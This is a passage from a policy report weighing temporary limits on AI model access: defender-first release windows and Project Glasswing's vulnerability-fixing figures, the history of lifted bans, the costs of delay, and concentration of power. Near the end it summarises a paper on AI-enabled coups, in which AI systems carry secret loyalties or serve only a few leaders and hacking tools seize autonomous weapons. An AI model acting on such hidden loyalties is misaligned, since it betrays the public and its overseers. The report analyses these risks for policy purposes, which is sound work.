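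Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide availability, and Toner favours limited delays of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by identifying a coming danger earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Knowledge gained during a restriction is therefore useful even if the developer can't keep the capability scarce, because defenders learn what to prepare for.

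Toner acknowledges that this might fail if several dangers arrive at once, if infrastructure proves too hard to fix in time, or if someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### Delay and adaptation

Toner's proposal combines two kinds of measure that *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats separately. "Capability-modifying" measures, such as staged release, change which AI systems exist or who can use them. Adaptation reduces the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of access. The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

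Bernardi and colleagues classify adaptations by when they interrupt the harm. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find, or defend against it by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can limit the damage, for instance with false documents it had planted among the real ones.

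On this account, a restriction protects people after it ends only if they have adapted while it lasted. The list also shows that people can prepare even for harms that cannot be repaired. For example, they can set penalties for fake sexual images in advance.

But adaptation doesn't always require restricting access. Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in British pedestrian deaths as an example of society adapting to cars when they were already in wide use, partly through speed limits and safety campaigns. They also see adaptation as a way to make open release safer. The case for delaying release depends on whether people would adapt too late without the delay and fast enough with it.

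### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey's Proposition 5 puts that last condition into numbers for a defender-first window. The selected defenders are protected only once they have put the model to use. The window succeeds if they do this before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Its chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years.

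The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the public release. To derive the formula, Commey multiplies the chance that defenders finish at each moment in the window by the chance that adversaries have not yet finished, and adds up the results.

In one of Commey's cases, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. With a one-year window, the fraction is 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.111, and the expression in brackets is 0.989. Multiplying them gives a chance of success of about 11%.

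| Deployment rate (μ) | Substitution rate (λ) | Window | Chance of success | Chance with an endless window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 year | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 5 months | 55% | 72% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% | 72% |

In the 11% case, extending the window from one year to forever barely raises the chance of success, while doubling the speed of deployment nearly doubles it. Extra time helps more at Commey's baseline rates (the last two rows), where extending the window from five months to a year raises the chance from 55% to 70%. Five months is roughly the lead that Claude Mythos Preview had over GLM-5.3.

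The formula describes one typical deployment, and if many organisations work at the same rate, it also gives the share that should finish in time. It leaves out faulty repairs, leaks from the selected group and differences between organisations. Commey adds that a selected group can substitute for broad access only if it covers much the same systems as the wider world and deploys protection in much the same way. A period of limited access that secures the largest software companies may leave a small water company exposed.

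### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run the largest public test of a defender-first window described so far in this report. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain critical software rather than make it generally available.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations | Defensive security work, with up to $100 million in usage credits |
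| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, a product that scans software | The newer Mythos 5 scans their code and returns findings and suggested fixes, but they can't use the model directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | Three levels of access, with existing Glasswing members moving to one called Specialized Access |

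Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the June expansion, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

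Anthropic also used the period to develop safeguards for a wider release. By June it was offering Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might also block some legitimate security work. Anthropic can learn how often that happens from public use of a hosted model, and then adjust the safeguards. The August arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), instead gives customers only a suggested repair, so they have no way to ask the model for an attack.

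### Many findings, fewer fixes

The search for flaws went quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

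Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some repairs, and that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found the low number of repairs strange, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge.

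The gap was still large in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 it had not yet reported. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he added that Anthropic's total findings had grown by 11,813 since early September, while the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

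Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment before publication, but its own figures are less bleak. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 629 repaired flaws as of 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, while the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. It adds that neither number covers repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read the figures.

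| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only 12% of the reported flaws. That share had doubled since 22 May, when the dashboard showed 97 repairs for 1,596 reports. But the number of reports without a known repair had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers completed 532 repairs in that time, or a little over three a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The estimate is rough because some reports are mistaken or duplicate others, and some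 repairs go unnoticed.

In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it was also "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" findings. The new service lets projects receive reports without waiting for human review, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and not yet assessed 9.

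That result doesn't necessarily contradict the outside firms' finding that 94% of the flaws they reviewed were real. The firms checked only about a sixth of all the findings, and their figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't think worth fixing. One project can't establish the error rate for the rest, but it does show how much work a maintainer may have to do to find a few minor flaws.

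Garrity also doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. He found 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. These counts don't show whether attackers had little use for most of the flaws or defenders repaired them in time.

For open-source software, the pace of checking and repairing flaws limits the benefit of restricted model access much more than the pace of finding them does. A better scanner or a few more months of exclusive access would mostly add to the flaws waiting to be checked or repaired. In the terms of Proposition 5, defenders got the model quickly but their deployment rate stayed low. After a repair is released, users still have to install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

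The period of limited access was more useful to organisations that could repair their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest example, though nobody outside the partner companies knows how many such repairs there have been. Anthropic also reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Those repairs did not depend on early access to Mythos Preview, so they are not a benefit of restricting it.

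KIberblick's own, much smaller project suggests that careful checking helps. KIberblick reported 120 flaws, each with evidence that maintainers could reproduce, to 15 open-source projects, and says that 80% of the flaws now have fixes. A project this small doesn't prove that the method would work for tens of thousands of findings, and checking each one takes time.

Anthropic has said since June that it wants to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it announced another $35 million for open-source security in the form of credits for using Claude. Claude can draft a repair in minutes, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether the repair is safe to release.

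## Whether strict limits are lifted later, and what they cost meanwhile

The fifth premise of the irreversibility argument is that those who set a limit can lift it if it proves too strict. Being able to lift it helps only if they do so before the delay has done lasting damage.

In the AI example, restricting the tool was worth 8 because the developer released it as soon as testers found it safe. If a needless limit instead stays in place with probability *s*, restricting the tool is worth 8(1 − *s*). Immediate release is worth 6, so it is better once *s* exceeds 25%. Even if the developer always lifts a needless limit, taking a quarter of period two to do it reduces the value of restriction to 6, the same as immediate release.

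The tests may also fail, which compounds this problem. If testers have an 85% chance of learning the truth, and the developer has an 85% chance of acting on good news, restriction is worth 8 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 5.8. That makes release the better choice, even though each chance looks high enough alone.

A permanent limit does less harm if people can still use the tool in some form. Suppose the developer never releases the weights but offers hosted access, which brings 4 of the 10 units of benefit in each period, does no harm, and ends if the tool proves dangerous. Hosted access is then worth 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2, still more than immediate release.

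### Barnett's two kinds of moratorium

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) divides moratoria on technology into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. His first group consists of the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous or contagious), and a partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His second contains the 1958 nuclear test moratorium and many countries' moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. He also cites Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

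| Limit | Began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' pause on some recombinant DNA research | 1974 | Most work resumed in 1975 under safety rules, which US officials began relaxing in 1978 |
| US regulator's order to the company 23andMe to stop selling genetic health reports | 2013 | The regulator allowed a first test in 2015 and disease-risk reports in 2017 |
| US pause on funding for some gain-of-function research | 2014 | Funding resumed in December 2017 with case-by-case review, but a presidential order suspended it again in May 2025 |
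| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| US budget clause that blocks trials of inheritable gene editing | 2015 | Congress has renewed it repeatedly |
| German moratorium on older reactors | 2011 | Parliament voted that year to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023 |

Some of these cases fit Barnett's groups poorly. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years, a long time for a young researcher on a short contract, and it returned in 2025, so lifting a limit isn't always final. The 1958 moratorium collapsed before the treaty was agreed. Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. The German moratorium after the accident therefore returned the country to an older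 policy that many voters had long supported.

A ban that lasts may also still be justified. Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests is as harmful as it was in 1963, and cloning a person would still be dangerous for the child. Premise 5 fails only when a limit stays in place after the reasons for it are gone.

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at 10% to 50%. He defines such a pause as legal restrictions on developing advanced AI that have no fixed, predictable end date and that delay its spread by more than ten years, compared with no restrictions. By "advanced AI" he means systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent thought. The estimate isn't the probability that a given temporary limit becomes permanent, and it includes restrictions that would be justified, so it can't serve as the value of *s*.

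Barnett gives several reasons to expect a pause to continue. If a law requires developers to prove that a system is safe, he doubts they could do so within decades, so officials would extend the pause by default. People who fear for their jobs might also defend it. Officials would be reluctant to end the pause because computer hardware would have improved in the meantime, and ending it could cause a sudden jump in capability. Finally, a government can keep a technology legal but regulate it so heavily that little gets built, which is how Barnett describes American nuclear power since about 1990.

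In the comments on Barnett's essay, one critic objected that a pause could allow time for safety research, and that officials could then permit the kinds of AI that experts judged safe. The critic also wanted to keep restricting any system that developers had not rigorously shown to be safe. For people with that view, a limit is working as intended if it lasts until someone proves the system safe. They disagree with Barnett mainly about how dangerous advanced AI is, and therefore about when a limit is no longer needed.

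### Who gets a limit lifted

The recombinant DNA pause ended quickly because the scientists who had imposed it also wanted to do the research. Later experiments suggested that the hazards were smaller than they had feared. Similarly, the order to 23andMe affected a company that had a strong incentive to produce the evidence the regulator asked for. In both cases, those affected knew specifically what they were losing and could act to get the limits lifted.

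The United States eventually relaxed its limits on exporting strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. During the Cold War it controlled these exports as if encryption were a weapon, and in the 1990s American companies could generally sell only deliberately weakened versions abroad. Software firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. Privacy campaigners challenged the controls in court, and strong encryption programs spread across borders anyway. President Bill Clinton removed commercial encryption from the weapons export rules in 1996, and in January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail products with keys of any length. Some controls remain, including review and reporting duties for certain products, but they no longer keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign users.

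The government lifted these controls on strong encryption because they had become expensive for a powerful industry and were achieving less each year. It had not found encryption harmless, and intelligence agencies still worried about criminals and hostile states using it.

### Supersonic flight

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land shows how long a limit can last when few people are able to fight it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the ban in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like noise an aircraft's shock waves make at ground level. The agency banned supersonic speed rather than limiting the noise because, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited.

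The FAA acknowledged from the start that aircraft might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. It offered special authorisations partly so that future aircraft could demonstrate this. The supersonic ban therefore included a way to find out whether it had become too strict, which many limits lack.

The FAA still took 53 years to propose a repeal. In 1990 it proposed take-off and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft, but it withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told it to modernise its supersonic rules. It first simplified the application for special authorisations, finishing in 2021. President Donald Trump ordered a repeal in June 2025. The deadline was 3 December, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

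The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late. Daleo called it the agency's first major step towards undoing the ban in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026). Under the proposed rule, an aircraft could fly faster than sound if the pressure of any boom at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The public had until 17 August to comment, so the 1973 ban was still in force that summer. The FAA said in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) that it planned to propose a second rule later in the year. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in March that would force the agency to act, and Greenberg Traurig reports that a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

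People who live under flight paths know when a sonic boom rattles their windows, but the people who lost most from the ban were harder to identify. They included passengers who would have flown on aircraft that nobody built and engineers who worked on something else. The ban probably also delayed the evidence against it, because a company has little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner that it can't sell for use over land.

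Better technology, new commercial interest and foreign competition eventually built political support for repealing the ban. The FAA now says that pilots can use flight techniques that keep booms from reaching the surface, and it presents the repeal as a way for the United States to lead the world in supersonic aviation. It also decided not to wait for an international noise standard, which Greenberg Traurig says is unlikely before about 2031. The original concern about booms was valid, and the new rule would still protect people from them, but the ban also covered flights that people on the ground wouldn't hear, and that part stayed in force after it was no longer needed.

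### Limits on AI so far

AI companies and governments have usually reversed their limits much faster. Commey calls OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. In August, two researchers at Brown University had already published a replica of the largest version.

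After releasing GPT-2's full weights, OpenAI took nearly six years to publish the weights of another language model, gpt-oss. It widened hosted access to GPT-3 much sooner, dropping the waiting list in November 2021, about 17 months after launch. A company may therefore lift one limit on schedule but keep restricting its models in other ways.

The US government withdrew its AI Diffusion Rule even faster. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to control exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most powerful closed models. Firms were due to comply with most of it from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Chip companies had lobbied against the rule, and several friendly governments disliked the limits it placed on them. The reversal is weak evidence for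 premise 5, because almost nobody had yet built a business, a bureaucracy or a habit around the rule.

Controls on chip exports to China had been in force since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased them by agreeing to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, and supporters of the change argued that Chinese customers would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers. No new evidence had shown that the original security concern was wrong.

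In all these cases, somebody with influence wanted the limit gone. This is some reason to expect *s* to be low for a restriction that costs a large AI company money. The cases are weaker evidence of a low *s* for restrictions that mainly hurt users without lobbyists, such as small research groups or hospitals in poor countries, and weaker still where a large company profits from the limit, as a seller of hosted access might from rules against open weights.

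These cases don't give a base rate for *s*. Barnett chose famous examples to illustrate a possibility, and this report added others because they are well documented. To estimate the chance that a needless limit persists, a researcher would need to list all limits on technology that later proved needless, including obscure ones, and count how many survived and for how long. People would disagree about which limits belonged on the list. Someone who thinks nuclear power is safe would include Germany's phase-out as a needless limit that persisted, but an opponent of nuclear power would not.

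### What people lose even when a limit ends

The simplest drawback of a temporary limit is that people go without the tool's benefits while it lasts. People missed little in the nine months before the largest version of GPT-2 was released, because its text often became incoherent. The same delay for a tool that speeds up the search for new drugs could lead to deaths, an irreversible harm.

A limit can also stop research from starting. A doctoral student who can't get a model's weights will choose another subject, and probably won't go back when the weights are released three years later. Such losses leave almost no record. In its summary of the supersonic proposal, the FAA gives a figure for only one saving, about $2.4 million in paperwork. It expects larger benefits from new aircraft and technology, but it can't count what engineers would have designed since 1973.

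Lost skills and firms may be the hardest to recover. Greenberg Traurig writes that decades of retreat from supersonic flight created barriers to deploying new supersonic technology, and that the proposed changes may not be enough to bring rapid innovation. An industry needs suppliers, test sites, experienced engineers and investors who believe it has a future, and a government can't create those by repealing a rule. Germany would face a similar problem if it decided to return to nuclear power, because operators have begun dismantling its reactors.

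Limits can also leave dangers behind after they are lifted. In 2015, security researchers discovered an attack called FREAK, which made web browsers and servers use the weak encryption that American companies had built in the 1990s to comply with export controls. Programmers had left this encryption in their software for compatibility, so it still endangered internet users 15 years after the government relaxed the controls.

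The recombinant DNA pause is evidence that a short limit need not do much lasting harm. It affected only certain experiments, most scientists expected to resume them soon, and Genentech was founded in 1976 to use the technology. A laboratory or company can survive a delay of several months much more easily than one of several decades.

### The price of waiting for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most ambitious estimate of the harm from delaying AI. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them.

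In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch therefore raises average life expectancy if the probability *x* that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

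That comparison is between launching now and never launching. If people can also wait while researchers make the system safer, the best delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*<sub>0</sub> the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

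*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. At the best launch date, the reduction in risk from waiting a little longer exactly balances the lives that people would lose in that time. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
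|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays in the table come from a high initial risk that falls at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, enjoy a better life after the launch, or are less willing to risk their lives. These change the delays but rarely make them very long. He adds that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

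He thinks safety research will probably go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. If pressed for a practical conclusion, he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This is closer to testing a finished model for a few weeks before publishing its weights than to a long ban on development.

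Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whose existence a catastrophe would prevent. He also argues that the model doesn't represent what most people want, because they would refuse to accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should at least consent before anyone takes such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

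Leaving out future people matters a great deal. Barnett recounts that Bostrom counted them in earlier work and concluded that a delay of more than ten million years might be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by a single percentage point. Barnett rejected that argument partly because it treats people alive today as replaceable. Bostrom says the new paper takes only one perspective and doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

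The estimate also has little bearing on open weights. A company that withholds a model's weights but lets medical researchers use the model through its servers delays their work far less than a ban on building the model would. The surgery comparison applies only to the extent that a restriction keeps people from a treatment they would otherwise get.

Waiting can itself be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses development to do more safety research. The pause removes the danger of taking the next step, but not the danger from the capability the laboratory already has. An extra month is worthwhile only if what researchers learn reduces later danger by more than the danger the existing capability poses during that month. The laboratory may also have more computing power when it resumes, so it may not follow the same path at the same speed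 as before.

### Limits that end too soon

Somebody who thinks a capability will stay dangerous for decades will worry instead that a limit will end too soon. If a limit has a 5% chance of lapsing each year, the chance that it lapses within 20 years is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. It is more likely than not to have lapsed after 14 years. Even with a yearly chance of only 1%, the chance of a lapse within 20 years is 18%. If developers publish the weights of a dangerous model during a lapse, reinstating the limit won't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

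In practice, the risk that a limit will fail varies from year to year, because limits tend to fail when a government changes or a rival gains an advantage. The nuclear test moratorium lasted less than three years, ending because the political reasons for restraint had changed, even though fallout was as dangerous as before. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

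Bostrom argues that if the leading AI developer pauses alone, the pause is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced international prohibition is more likely to last too long, because development couldn't continue anywhere else. He also describes how officials could keep postponing a launch without ever choosing a ban, because each time the date arrives, the immediate risk seems more important than the distant benefit. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one actor or an international body controlled the timing.

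Competition removes necessary limits as well as needless ones. If rivals can easily undermine a limit, it is less likely to become a permanent burden, but also less likely to keep a dangerous capability scarce. Supporters of restriction therefore can't assume that a limit will last as long as the danger does and then soon disappear.

Both failures can be added to the AI example. Let *e* be the chance that a limit on a dangerous tool lapses at the start of period two, which brings an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 × *e*, or 12*e*. Restricting the tool is then worth 8(1 − *s*) − 12*e*. If *s* and *e* are both 10%, this comes to 7.2 − 1.2 = 6, the same as immediate release. An extra percentage point of *e* lowers this value one and a half times as much as an extra point of *s*, so making the limit somewhat harder to lift would be worthwhile if it reduced *e* by as much as it raised *s*. If the possible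 loss were 30 instead of 60, a lapse would do less harm than a needless limit, and a rule that was easier to lift would be better.

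## Whether restriction concentrates offensive capability

While a tool is restricted, its developer can still use it, and so can any partners and government agencies the developer admits. Everyone else can neither match them nor check what they are doing. The calculations so far have left this out by assuming that a restricted tool does nothing while the limit lasts. If the tool helps people break into computer systems, restriction leaves that ability with a small group. If that group can make its temporary advantage permanent, then premise 6 of the irreversibility argument, that restriction does no irreversible harm of comparable size, is false.

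### Howard's early version

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made this case in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. His essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developing the most capable models. Many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never be used to do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to limit the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But staff at the company that runs the service still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could. Howard therefore expects the largest companies to pull further ahead.

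He then argues that criminals and spies could also obtain the full model through bribery, blackmail or hacking. Any large company or government could train its own for about $100 million, his estimate of the price in 2023. People who want power would look for jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. Everyone else would have only the restricted service.

Howard's reasoning has the same form as the argument he opposes. He thinks licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society. If AI does become that powerful, licensing could make a few groups stronger than any state. He doubts anyone could undo this peacefully, because he believes only violence has historically ended such large differences in power. He therefore wants governments to go slowly and keep their options open, which is premise 2 applied to restriction instead of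 release.

Howard says both that restriction would be futile, because files are easy to copy, and that it would concentrate power. These claims are in some tension, and both can be true only if copies reach some people and not others. Howard expects states, rich companies and organised crime to get the full model, while law-abiding people with little money do not. Commey describes a similar pattern, in which a restriction delays ordinary defenders longer than sophisticated attackers.

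Howard also wrote "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since 2023 has made that forecast a poor reason for delay, but it has not weakened his worry about concentration, which becomes more serious if AI advances quickly.

### Renting instead of owning

In his August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on "digital feudalism", Ben Brooks worries more about dependence than about attack. He expects workers, small businesses and public agencies to need the best models, which they will have to rent from a few companies if the models stay closed. An auditor who has a model's weights can test whether it suppresses certain answers or puts hidden flaws into the code it writes, while a customer of a hosted service mostly has to trust what the company says.

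Users of open models can also adapt them. By the time Brooks wrote, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

A company could gain offensive capability from other organizations' dependence on its hosted model. If a bank uses the model to write and check its software, the company could in principle make the model overlook certain flaws, and the bank couldn't discover this by examining the model.

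Brooks accepts that nobody may be able to withdraw an open model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower the risk of misuse by keeping their models closed. He would still allow publication by default and restrict it only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk. If necessary, he would require developers to get outside evaluations before release. In 2025 he judged that even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since made that judgment out of date for hacking. This weakens his case for publishing frontier models, but his point about dependence doesn't rely on that judgment.

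### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, looks for an alternative to both unrestricted development and central control. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin writes that delaying technology is very harmful, but that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and needs special care.

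Buterin calls his approach "d/acc". Unchained explains that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better ventilation against airborne disease or software that resists intrusion, to advance faster than those that help people attack. If many people can defend themselves, attackers gain less, and nobody has to rely on a central protector. Buterin objects to safety plans that give a small group great power and little outside scrutiny, because such plans work only as long as the group behaves well.

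Vitalik Buterin doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. In January 2025 he proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). He also suggested a mechanism for a "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, which could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%. Such a pause would also bind the leading companies, which a ban on open weights would leave free to use their own models.

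### How a lead could become permanent

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a group might lock in its advantage. The paper is about AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written, with skills beyond those of the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They argue that a company's executives, a head of state or military officials could use such AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

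Today anyone who attempts a coup needs many helpers, and soldiers and officials can refuse. Leaders could avoid depending on them by replacing people with AI systems that obey only those leaders, or by building secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. A few people might also have sole access to the strongest AI, which is the danger most closely tied to restriction.

The authors expect fewer companies to stay at the frontier as training costs rise and AI begins to speed up AI research. Governments might also merge development into a single national project for security reasons. A developer with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. Safety policies would widen the gap, because companies would keep their most dangerous capabilities private and delay releasing others. The authors warn that once AI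 research accelerates, a delay of months could mean an enormous difference in capability.

Access could narrow inside a company too. Ordinary engineers might lose access to a model with dangerous hacking skills, while the chief executive demanded unmonitored use of it to save time or reduce legal liability. If AI systems had taken over most of the research, few employees would be left who could notice. When the paper was written, companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

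In one of their scenarios, an army relies on autonomous weapons. If a single company's AI helped design most of them, many might share the same flaws. A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could find those flaws, disable some of the weapons and take over others. It might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Afterwards the group could use AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, and might stay in power indefinitely, with no court or election able to end its exclusive access.

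The authors call the risk of such a coup alarmingly high but don't put a number on it. They think countermeasures could make it very low if work on them starts early enough.

They also don't conclude that developers should simply publish their weights. Making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, they say, but some capabilities are too dangerous for that. They recommend different access for different capabilities:

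| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking and cyber defence | People who secure critical systems first, under monitoring by several parties, and others later |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, outside auditors and evaluators |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, and otherwise many independent groups, including all political parties |

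They want trusted outsiders to have the same access to AI capabilities in strategy and persuasion as the company's executives and the head of state. They would also avoid a single national AI project unless other risks made it necessary, though they accept that one could reduce racing between companies and better protect model weights from theft.

### The example with a permanent loss

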